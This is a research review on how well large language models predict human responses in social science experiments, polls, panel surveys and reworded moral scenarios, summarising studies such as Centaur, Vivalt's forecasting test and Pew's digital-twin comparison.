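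*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond in each condition. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorized results can't explain the accuracy.

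Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size, because the correlation stays the same if every prediction is three times too large. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier tests in which language models overestimated effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10 to 32 percent of the time.

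Results for field experiments are harder to interpret. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But they took the experiments from well-known economics papers, which a model may well have read.

Testing a model on an unpublished study rules out recall of that study's result, but the study may still resemble others in the training data. If it tests an old idea with new wording, for example, the model can infer the result from those other studies.

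### Forecasting results from 2026

The most careful recent test is Vivalt's (2026) *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often register a public description of a study before running it. Vivalt found registered studies whose results first appeared in 2026, and had language models write forecasting questions from the registrations without seeing the results. The tested models then read each registration and forecast the effects without internet access. After matching questions to results and removing poor matches, Vivalt had 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

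The table covers the 21 papers released since May 2026, after the newest model's training data ended. Errors are in squared standard deviations. The last column subtracts the error caused by chance variation in the studies' own results, and covers the 19 papers with the data needed to do this.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
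| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Zero for every effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

GPT-6 Astra's error is 39 percent lower than the error from guessing the average effect in the other papers, or 55 percent lower after the correction. Its median miss is 0.053 standard deviations. The earlier problem of exaggerated effects also seems much smaller, because the line relating forecasts to results has a slope of 0.86, and a slope of 1 would mean no exaggeration.

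Contamination is an unlikely explanation. Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, although its training data ended in August 2025, about nine months before the first of these results came out. When Vivalt asked the models to report any results they recalled, they reported none from the papers in the sample, but some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because of earlier disclosures.

However, the sample probably favours the models. The analysis includes only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions originally written, and Vivalt chose studies with detailed registrations, in which researchers often state what they expect to find. Studies with longer descriptions also tended to be easier to forecast.

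The model reads a study plan and predicts a number for the group, with a range of uncertainty, without simulating any individual people. For five of the six models tested, the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained between 75 and 83 percent. A language model can therefore forecast an experiment quite well without any information about who took part in it.

### Games nobody had played

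Another way to avoid contamination is to invent a new experiment. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) started from a game in which two players each request an amount of money from 11 to 20. Both receive what they asked for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, but if she expects that, she should ask for 18, and so on.

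Manning and Horton wrote prompts describing different depths of reasoning, gave them to copies of GPT-4o, and chose the mixture of copies that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in the original experiment. On four new games, the mixture reduced prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with GPT-4o without these prompts.

They then generated 883,320 games, some cooperative and others zero-sum, by varying the available choices, the bonus and how the game allocates money. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the mixture, built months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.48 times as much as a well-known model of how people reason about each other, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory.

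Because the games were a random sample, this average should hold for the whole collection. It is a less reliable guide to any single game, since only about three people played each one. All the games were derived from the one Manning and Horton started with.

Other prompts were based on historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed on others, so a persona that fits the known data may be useless for a new question. The successful prompts describe ways that some people in the population reason, but they don't show which player will reason in which way.

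### Training on past experiments

Training a model on old experiments might help it predict the results of new ones. Kolluri and colleagues tested this with data from a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples. Their dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned small open models to predict a participant's response from the person's demographics, the experimental condition and the question.

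The researchers ran three tests on one of the models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, that differ in what the fine-tuning data left out. The distance is again between the distributions of simulated and human answers, but here it is calculated within each condition and on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What was new | Distance before fine-tuning | After | Individual-level accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
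| A condition | 0.219 | 0.077 | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| A question | 0.224 | 0.125 | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| The whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 65 percent for new conditions, 44 percent for new questions and 30 percent for new studies. The tests use different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy at the group level seems to fall as novelty increases. The new studies were left out of the fine-tuning data, but their results come from a public archive, so the original models may have been trained on some of them.

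In new studies, fine-tuning made the simulated group's answers more realistic but individual predictions slightly worse. The trade-off was larger for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The distance between its simulated answer distribution and the real one fell from 0.205 to 0.151, while its accuracy fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. We'd expect this if the model had learned the right spread of answers without learning who gives which answer. If answers follow a bell curve, predicting the average for everyone misses by 0.80 standard deviations on average, while giving each person a random answer from exactly the right distribution misses by 1.13.

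Kolluri and colleagues also trained the models to prefer a person's real answer to the answer of someone with different demographics. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 74.0 percent but reduced the distance only to 0.181. A researcher forecasting an experiment would therefore choose a different version of the model from one simulating a participant.

### Centaur and its four kinds of novelty

Centaur is a single model intended to predict human choices in any psychology experiment that can be described in text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Many of the experiments use repeated tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

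Centaur predicts one choice at a time, and its input includes the choices the person has already made in that session. Its only data about the person therefore comes from the task it is predicting.

Binz and colleagues score the model's predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The table shows these averages converted back into probabilities. The rows aren't comparable because the experiments offer different numbers of options.

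| What was new | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The task structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur's advantage over plain Llama doesn't shrink as the tasks become less familiar. It also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, that were missing from its training data, Psych-101. But some of the tasks are less novel than their descriptions suggest. For example, Psych-101 has no experiments with exactly three slot machines, but it has some with two or more than three.

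### Criticisms, and the 2026 follow-up

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, because the model can continue a real person's pattern. In a whole simulated session, the model can use only its own earlier choices, so mistakes can build up. When Binz and colleagues ran whole simulated sessions of one slot-machine task, Centaur's average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8.

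*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found worse results on other tasks. Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised model on a task where the better option changes partway through, but it simulated behaviour poorly. The paper also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. The specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation, and Centaur kept applying old rules much more often than people do.

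Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in all 160 cases, predicting how a story about somebody in an experiment continues, rather than taking part in the experiment. These objections matter a great deal for psychological theory but less for forecasting, which only requires a good continuation of the story. Still, we have less reason to trust a model with no mechanism far from its training data.

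*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply. It introduces a much larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was based on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This answers the worry that Centaur had only learned its training tasks, but not the objections about mechanism.

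The paper's main result is that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, usually made models worse at predicting human choices. The decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Most simulators use post-trained models, so they may be less accurate as a result.

Adding facts about the participant to the prompt, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, made practically no difference, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. This held even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. This may be because the participant's earlier choices in the session already reveal most of what such facts could add.

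*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) notes that neither dataset follows anyone across experiments, so neither can show whether a person's behaviour in one experiment helps predict her behaviour in another. It also finds that models trained on Psych-101 stop improving on familiar kinds of task while they still have a lot of room to improve on unfamiliar ones.

### Polls are harder than effects

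A poll measures the level of opinion, so a model's general errors don't cancel out as they can when an experiment compares groups. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared surveys of digital twins with surveys of real people in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). They concluded that the twins estimate public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

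Pew covers "timely and topical" questions in a separate chapter, but a topical question is new to a model only if the poll, and the events it asks about, came after the model's training data ended. The overall finding is good evidence that the twins misjudge the public, but weak evidence about how much of the error comes from novelty.

Elections give a cleaner test, since nobody can train a model on a result that doesn't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with polling averages from the same day for 14 US Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 points for the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in synthetic data doing worse.

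### From the group to the person

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether accuracy about groups and accuracy about individuals improve together, as they should if both come from the same ability. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 ways of changing people's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic simulated each participant from a profile. Errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

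| Method | Average error for individuals | Average error for treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions fitted to human answers | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, plain prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| The same, with examples of similar people | 22.8 to 25.0 | Worse than the plain prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| The same, reasoning from a psychological theory | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

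Showing the models real answers from similar people gave the best individual predictions but usually made the predicted effects less accurate. Telling them to reason from a theory linking values, beliefs and behaviour gave the most accurate effects of the three prompts, but improved individual predictions only in some cases and worsened them in others. It also exaggerated the link between belief and action the most. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with action among real participants, compared with 0.39 in simulations using the plain prompt and 0.75 in those using the theory. These models are weak by current standards, so the size of the errors is probably out of date, but even with stronger models, the prompt that best predicts individuals won't necessarily be the one that best predicts effects.

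An experiment also can't show how the treatment affected each participant, because each person usually sees only one condition. An average rise of 0.3 points could mean that everyone moved up by 0.3, or that four people in ten moved up by a point, one in ten moved down by a point and the rest didn't move. A forecast of 0.3 would be correct in both cases, but it wouldn't identify who moved down in the second.

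Good group forecasts suggest that the model's prior is close to the human average on new questions. Such a prior makes predictions about individuals more accurate, but it does the same for the demographics-only baseline, as happened with Opus 5.5 on the General Social Survey. A model could forecast the group results of every new experiment perfectly and still have no person-specific signal.

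## Predicting the same people's answers in later years

Panel surveys question the same people year after year, so they can show whether a particular person changes her mind, which a forecast for a group can't. The LISS panel has followed Dutch households since 2007. Its members regularly answer core questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, politics and religion, as well as one-off surveys.

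In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues used panel members' answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. In the core task, they gave the simulators people's answers to earlier one-off surveys and had them predict answers to the 2023 core questions. In the one-off task, they gave the simulators people's most recent core answers and had them predict answers to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024. Each task covered 500 people. The researchers kept the panel's mix of ages, genders and households, but chose the people in each group with the most answers on file.

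The simulators received the data in four ways. The simplest prompt contained 34 background facts. The second added a profile of up to 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's past answers. The other two also added up to 20 past answers, about one per target question, with one prompt selecting them by shared words and the other by embedding similarity. The table shows how often the simulated answers exactly matched people's real answers.

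| What the simulator sees | Core, GPT-5.4 | Core, Gemini 3 Flash | One-off, GPT-5.4 | One-off, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not tested | 44.5% | not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| The same, plus answers with similar words | 52.9% | 53.6% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus answers with similar embeddings | 53.1% | 53.4% | 45.2% | 46.2% |

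A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about 2 points below GPT-5.4 on the core questions. For all three models, adding past answers to the background facts raised accuracy by 2 to 2.5 points in the core task and about 1 point in the one-off task. Without a retest, we can't say exactly how much this narrows the gap between the models' accuracy with background facts alone and people's consistency with their own answers. If people would repeat 70 to 80 percent of their answers after two weeks, GPT-5.4's gain of 2.4 points on the core questions closes 8 to 12 percent of that gap.

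Jia and colleagues also grouped the real people and the simulated people separately by how similar their answers were, then compared the two groupings. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. On the core questions, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data scored 0.011 or less. The exception scored 0.133, with a wide margin of error. The paper's figures for the one-off surveys conflict, with scores of 0.04 to 0.32 in one place and mostly below 0.04 in another.

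### Which answers the simulators got wrong

Errors were most common on questions that divided people and for people who tended to give rare answers. Always guessing the most common answer would produce some of this pattern, because that guess is usually right when people mostly agree and wrong for anyone with a rare view.

The errors are fairly predictable. GPT-5.4 with retrieved answers was right about 53 percent of the time on the core questions. A set of decision trees predicted whether GPT-5.4 would be right with 76 percent accuracy, mostly from how varied the real answers were and how many options the question had. The trees were still 70.5 percent accurate without information about how people had answered, which isn't available for a new question.

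The Dutch simulators did relatively well on politics and values, whereas Peng and colleagues found low correlations on political outcomes in their new experiments. But the Dutch breakdown by subject compares only the distributions of simulated and real answers, while the correlations measure how well the simulations rank individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) draws a similar distinction using the World Values Survey and a US election survey.

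The data may also have differed. Peng and colleagues' records contained little about politics beyond party and ideology, while the Dutch one-off surveys included some political topics. But we can't tell whether the simulators were better at identifying who holds which view without between-person correlations for the Dutch political questions.

### A new topic as well as a new year

The small gains in the Dutch study may not be due to the passage of time. On the General Social Survey, adding answers from the same round of data collection improved the predictions of GPT-4o, an older model, by almost 9 points over demographics alone. But these included answers to closely related questions, and the simulators saw nearly all of them, while those in the Dutch study saw a summary and a small selection.

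In both Dutch tasks, the target questions come from a different kind of survey as well as a later year. The panel had asked many of the core questions before, but the simulators didn't see people's earlier answers to them. The answers they did see came from one-off surveys, some older than others. So the drop in accuracy could come from the change of topic, the change of year or the way the data was supplied.

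To test predictions for a new year, researchers have to keep the question the same so that only the date changes, whereas for a new topic they have to remove earlier answers to the target question.

### How much views change over the years

Sociologists disagree about how much adults' attitudes change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compare two accounts in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. In one, people form settled dispositions early in life, and their later answers vary around a fixed position. In the other, people keep updating their views as they encounter new information.

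The accounts imply different patterns over time, which a simple model can show. Suppose everyone's position drifts at the same steady rate. The correlation between answers *t* years apart is then

correlation = r × sᵗ

where r is the correlation over a gap too short for any real change, and s is the stability of people's underlying positions from one year to the next. If r is 0.75 and positions never change, s is 1 and the correlation stays at 0.75 for life. If s is 0.98, it falls only to 0.69 after four years but to 0.50 after twenty. Slow change is therefore easy to miss in a short panel.

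Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey's 2006 to 2014 panels, which followed each person for about four years. The results were mixed but somewhat favoured the idea that people's dispositions are settled. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes mainly from short panels, while longer ones show people changing after major life transitions. It uses six long-running panels to test a model that allows for both early influences and later change.

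*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have reached different conclusions because they asked whether people change instead of how much. It proposes measuring how much of the systematic variation in people's answers comes from personal change. This share matters for simulation because, if it is small, a ten-year-old interview may be nearly as useful as a new one for most attitudes.

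Some answers are much less stable. In British election panels, the share of voters who switched party rose from about 13 percent in the 1960s to 43 percent in 2015, according to *A small-area ecological approach for estimating vote changes and their determinants* (2025). Predicting that people would vote as they did last time would have worked well in the 1960s but poorly by 2015.

### Repeating the last answer

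A test of how time alone affects accuracy would use a question that a panel has asked for many years. The simulator would get everything known about a person up to some year, including her answer to that question, and predict her answer one, two, five and ten years later. The baseline would be to repeat her last answer. Running the test again without giving the simulator that answer would show how quickly the rest of her record goes out of date. The German panel that Kinzinger and Hartmann used has suitable data going back four decades, although they simulated only its 2023 wave.

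Accuracy alone would mislead even in this test. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question in 2020 and again in 2026, and 80 give the same answer both times.

| Method | Correct for the 80 who gave the same answer | Correct for the 20 who switched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last answer | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Simulator A | 76 | 1 | 77% |
| Simulator B | 64 | 13 | 77% |

Simulator A predicts that five people will switch, and one of them does. Picking five people at random would do equally well on average, because one person in five switched. Simulator B predicts that 29 people will switch and is right about 13 of them, or 45 percent. The two simulators have the same overall accuracy, and both are less accurate than the baseline, but only B predicts who will switch better than chance.

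The share of the gap closed doesn't distinguish the simulators either. If predictions from demographics alone are 60 percent accurate and people's two-week consistency is 85 percent, each simulator closes 68 percent of the gap, but Simulator A does so almost entirely by repeating people's old answers.

Some people who switch answers haven't changed their minds. With a two-week consistency of 85 percent, 15 people in 100 would give a different answer after just two weeks. If answers that don't match a person's underlying view are equally likely at any time and in either direction, about 14 of the 20 who switched hold the same view as before, and about 6 changed their minds.

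About half of those 14 slips happened in 2020, and a simulator can predict these switches without foreseeing any change in opinion. If someone's 2020 answer was out of character, the rest of her record may suggest what she usually thinks, and she will probably return to that view in 2026. A simulator can therefore predict her 2026 answer better than her last answer does, just by estimating her usual view more accurately.

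For this reason, the average of several earlier answers is a harder baseline to beat. If nobody's position changes and r is 0.75, the last answer correlates with the next one at 0.75, while the average of the last four correlates with it at 0.83. Researchers could also use people's forecasts of their own later answers as a baseline.

Predictions over long intervals are hard to test because people leave panels. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes a contest to predict who in the LISS panel would have a child. Most of the target group, people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 who had taken part before then, were no longer in the panel in 2021 to 2023. If people whose lives are changing are more likely to leave, a test on those who remain will make people look more stable than they are.

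### Finance chiefs, quarter by quarter

The closest existing test covers chief financial officers (CFOs) of American public companies. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) used 6,075 responses to a survey that asks CFOs to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The responses date from 2002 to 2025. GPT-5.4 predicted each one from facts about the company, a web search restricted to the time before the survey, and up to 12 of the CFO's ratings from the previous three years.

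The earlier ratings were by far the most useful information. On one set of 3,594 responses, predictions based on the company facts and web search explained about 10 percent of the variance, those based on the earlier ratings alone explained 31 percent, and those based on all the information combined explained 38 percent. Without the earlier ratings, the model gave nearly all CFOs similar scores in any given quarter.

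Graham and colleagues then checked whether the model was just repeating each person's previous answer. Using 1,980 responses from people who had also answered the previous survey, they fitted a regression with both the previous answer and the model's prediction. Among CFOs with the same previous answer, a prediction 10 points higher went with a real answer about 5 points higher. The difference was still about 3 points after they removed each company's average and each quarter's average. This suggests the model can partly predict when a particular CFO will be more optimistic than usual.

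But the model saw up to 12 earlier ratings and their average, so even if it predicted no change, it had an advantage over a baseline that used only the last answer. Removing each company's long-run average partly corrects for this, but a recent average can still pick up slow drift. A regression on the same ratings would be a fairer baseline.

The model may also have used information about what later happened to some of the companies, even though it was instructed to ignore it. Its predictions for early 2020 didn't anticipate the pandemic, which is some evidence against this, but only for one quarter. Many of the intervals are only a few months, so the results provide little evidence about predictions five or ten years ahead.

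The model did about as well on CFOs' optimism about their own companies, but worse on the revenue growth they expected. For those who had answered consecutive surveys, its predictions of expected growth added no statistically significant information to their previous answer.

### Predicting who will change

Models can predict some changes in people's circumstances. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on the life histories of about 65,000 members of the German panel. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next major event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, 61.6 percent of the time. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for XGBoost.

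Some of these events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as the end of military service follows its start. XGBoost was only 3.4 points behind when predicting the type of event alone. The model's main advantage was in predicting when events happen, and it learned typical timings from thousands of other lives. If major transitions change people's attitudes, predicting the transitions could help predict the new attitudes, but that requires a second step of predicting opinions from events.

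Models seem to have trouble with that step even over a few minutes. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models received each person's first rating and the same comments, and predicted the second rating.

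The average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points. People usually kept their first rating, but those who changed it often changed it by a lot. The models predicted changes that were more frequent and smaller than the real ones. They also failed to predict which comments a person would find most convincing, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

All six models produced systematically wrong second ratings when they had to guess the first rating from demographics and personality. Such errors can build up when a model simulates years of change in small steps, because each step starts from the model's previous guess. Pohl and colleagues call this build-up "simulation drift". Random variation adds to it. For example, the simulated people in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* switched sides about twice as often as real people.

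### Telling a simulator what year it is

A simulator with an old record might do better if it were given the current date and told what had happened since. Zhang and Ma tested something similar with a panel that surveyed the same Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. For the August 2020 survey, they gave four models the correct date, a wrong date or no date, along with information about the real pandemic or an invented one. Accuracy changed by no more than half a point for three of the models. The fourth was somewhat less accurate when it received a past date or the invented pandemic.

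The models usually recognised the date and events but seem to have made little use of them. Each prompt also contained the person's other answers from the same survey, including answers about the pandemic. These answers probably already reflected most of what the date could have added. A record from 2019 with a description of the following year would be a much better test of whether a model can bring someone's views up to date.

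Evidence on longer gaps comes from surveys that questioned different people each year. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used people's answers to privacy questions in Pew surveys to write descriptions of them, then used the descriptions to simulate later surveys. The table shows results for descriptions based on what people did or would do to protect their privacy. A score of 1 means the simulated and real distributions of answers are identical.

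| Source of the descriptions | Survey predicted | Score | Score with descriptions from the predicted survey itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2019 | 0.716 | 0.817 |
| 2014 | 2023 | 0.676 | 0.780 |
| 2019 | 2023 | 0.782 | 0.780 |

Using the 2014 descriptions lowers the score by about 0.10 whether the gap is five years or nine, while using the 2019 descriptions over a four-year gap doesn't lower it. Fawaz and colleagues attribute the low score over nine years to changes in technology and behaviour, but the 2014 survey also drew on a different panel and asked different questions, which could explain the loss just as well as the passage of time. Descriptions based on people's attitudes in 2014 even predicted answers to the 2023 survey slightly better than those based on attitudes in 2023, at 0.808 compared with 0.744. With margins of error of about 0.03 on each score, these results can't show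 how quickly a description goes out of date.

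## Reworded, hypothetical and counterfactual scenarios

How far researchers can check a prediction about what someone would say or do in different circumstances depends on the kind of scenario. They can't check it by waiting, as they could a prediction about 2030.

An interviewer can ask the nurse what she would do if her hospital closed. Her answer to this hypothetical question is ground truth for what she will say, but not for what she would actually do.

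Suppose instead that she joins an experiment, reads an article about understaffed wards and then rates her support for a nurses' strike. How would she have rated it if she had read the other group's article, which was on a different topic? Reading that article is a counterfactual condition for her, because other people did it but she didn't.

Finally, a counterfactual question might ask what she would think of the strike if she had never trained as a nurse. Researchers cannot rerun her life, and they have no group of similar people who were randomly kept out of nursing.

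### Why half of the comparison is always missing

Statisticians describe the experiment with two potential outcomes for each person *i*. Y_i(1) is the rating she would give after the understaffing article, and Y_i(0) is the rating she would give after the other one. D_i is 1 if she reads the understaffing article and 0 if she doesn't. Researchers see only

Y_i = D_i × Y_i(1) + (1 − D_i) × Y_i(0)

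The effect of the article on the nurse is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Because she read it (D_i = 1), nobody ever sees Y_i(0), her outcome if she had read the other article instead. Giving her the other article afterwards doesn't recover Y_i(0), because by then she has read both.

Group averages are easier to estimate. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so each group's average rating estimates what the average would have been if everyone had been in that condition.

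The average effect doesn't show who moved in which direction. If 60 percent of those who read the understaffing article support the strike, compared with 40 percent of the others, the article may have won over 20 percent of people and put off nobody, or won over 60 percent and turned the other 40 percent against the strike. Adding more participants wouldn't show which happened.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) applies this to simulators. Researchers can compare the simulated answers in each condition with real ones, but they can't check how the same person's answers in the two conditions are related. A simulator could reproduce the 60 and the 40 percent exactly and still be wrong about whom the article persuaded.

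Running a simulator in both conditions produces a pair of answers for each person, but the difference between them is partly noise. If random variation gives each simulated answer a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two separate runs will have a standard deviation of 1.13 points even when the article has no effect. Laudy's remedy is to use the same random draw for both runs. But nobody can observe how closely a real person's two answers are related, so nobody can confirm that the remedy reproduces that relationship.

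Work on physical simulators suggests a way to use a person's known answer when predicting their answer to a counterfactual question. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat pushed by a hidden current and asks where it would have gone under different steering in the same current. The paper proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer this on its own, whatever its size or the amount of data. The proposed method starts from the observed outcome and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the alternative action and the actual one. On four simulated systems, this raised the share of variance explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent.

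Suppose the nurse rated her support at 6 out of 7 after reading the understaffing article, and her simulator predicts 5 after that article and 4 after the other one. The corrected estimate of her missing answer is 6 + (4 − 5), or 5, which preserves the effect of whatever the simulator missed about her. The method assumes that the hidden influence and the action affect her answer separately. This may often be false for people, since the same trait that makes someone support strikes can also make an article about understaffing more persuasive to them.

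Another shortcut is to subtract the simulated answer in one condition from the person's real answer in the other. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, point out that averaging these differences gives a biased estimate of the effect unless the simulator is right on average in both conditions. They recommend instead running the experiment on people and including the simulated answers as a variable in the regression. Useless predictions then do no harm, and predictions that correlate at ρ with the real answers reduce the variance of the estimate by a share of ρ². The correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found in their new experiments would reduce it by about 4 percent.

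### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter, in each of 30 short descriptions of good and bad deeds from earlier studies. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Centaur rated both sets.

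| Original deed | Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | *rightfully* convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | its *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
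| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour | an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | *taking* his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Driving an hour out of the way to fetch a friend | a *second* | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

GPT-4o mini's ratings barely shifted in response to most of the changes, though they shifted slightly more than people's did for the wounded fighter's hand. The next table shows correlations across the 30 deeds. Its fourth column shows how well each model would have done on the reworded deeds if it had kept its old ratings.

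| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | If it had kept its old ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text that looks similar rather than text that has a similar meaning, and that psychologists shouldn't use models as participants.

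The drop from 0.99 is less dramatic than it looks, because the original figure was easy to reach. People rated 16 of the original deeds as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad, with none in between. Labelling each deed simply "good" or "bad" gives a correlation of 0.99 with their ratings. The original test therefore didn't show that the models could make the finer moral distinctions needed for the reworded deeds, many of which people rated near zero.

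People also disagreed more about the reworded deeds. Ratings of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners averaged −1.35 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.93 points. Ratings of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection still averaged 1.76, which suggests that some participants read "into" as *across*.

Still, a model that gives the mosquito the same rating as the neighbour has missed an important difference. The main question is whether this failure is a lasting feature of language models or poor reading by weak ones. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings by more than half as much as people did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models respond only to surface wording. All four models are also weak by current standards, and a 2026 model would very probably distinguish the mosquito from the neighbour. Nobody seems to have published results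 for such a model on these 30 items, so it is unknown whether better reading would also make a model's ratings change by as much as people's do.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered moral dilemmas in ways that usually make people more willing to break a rule. They spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victim's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested shifted in the same direction, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

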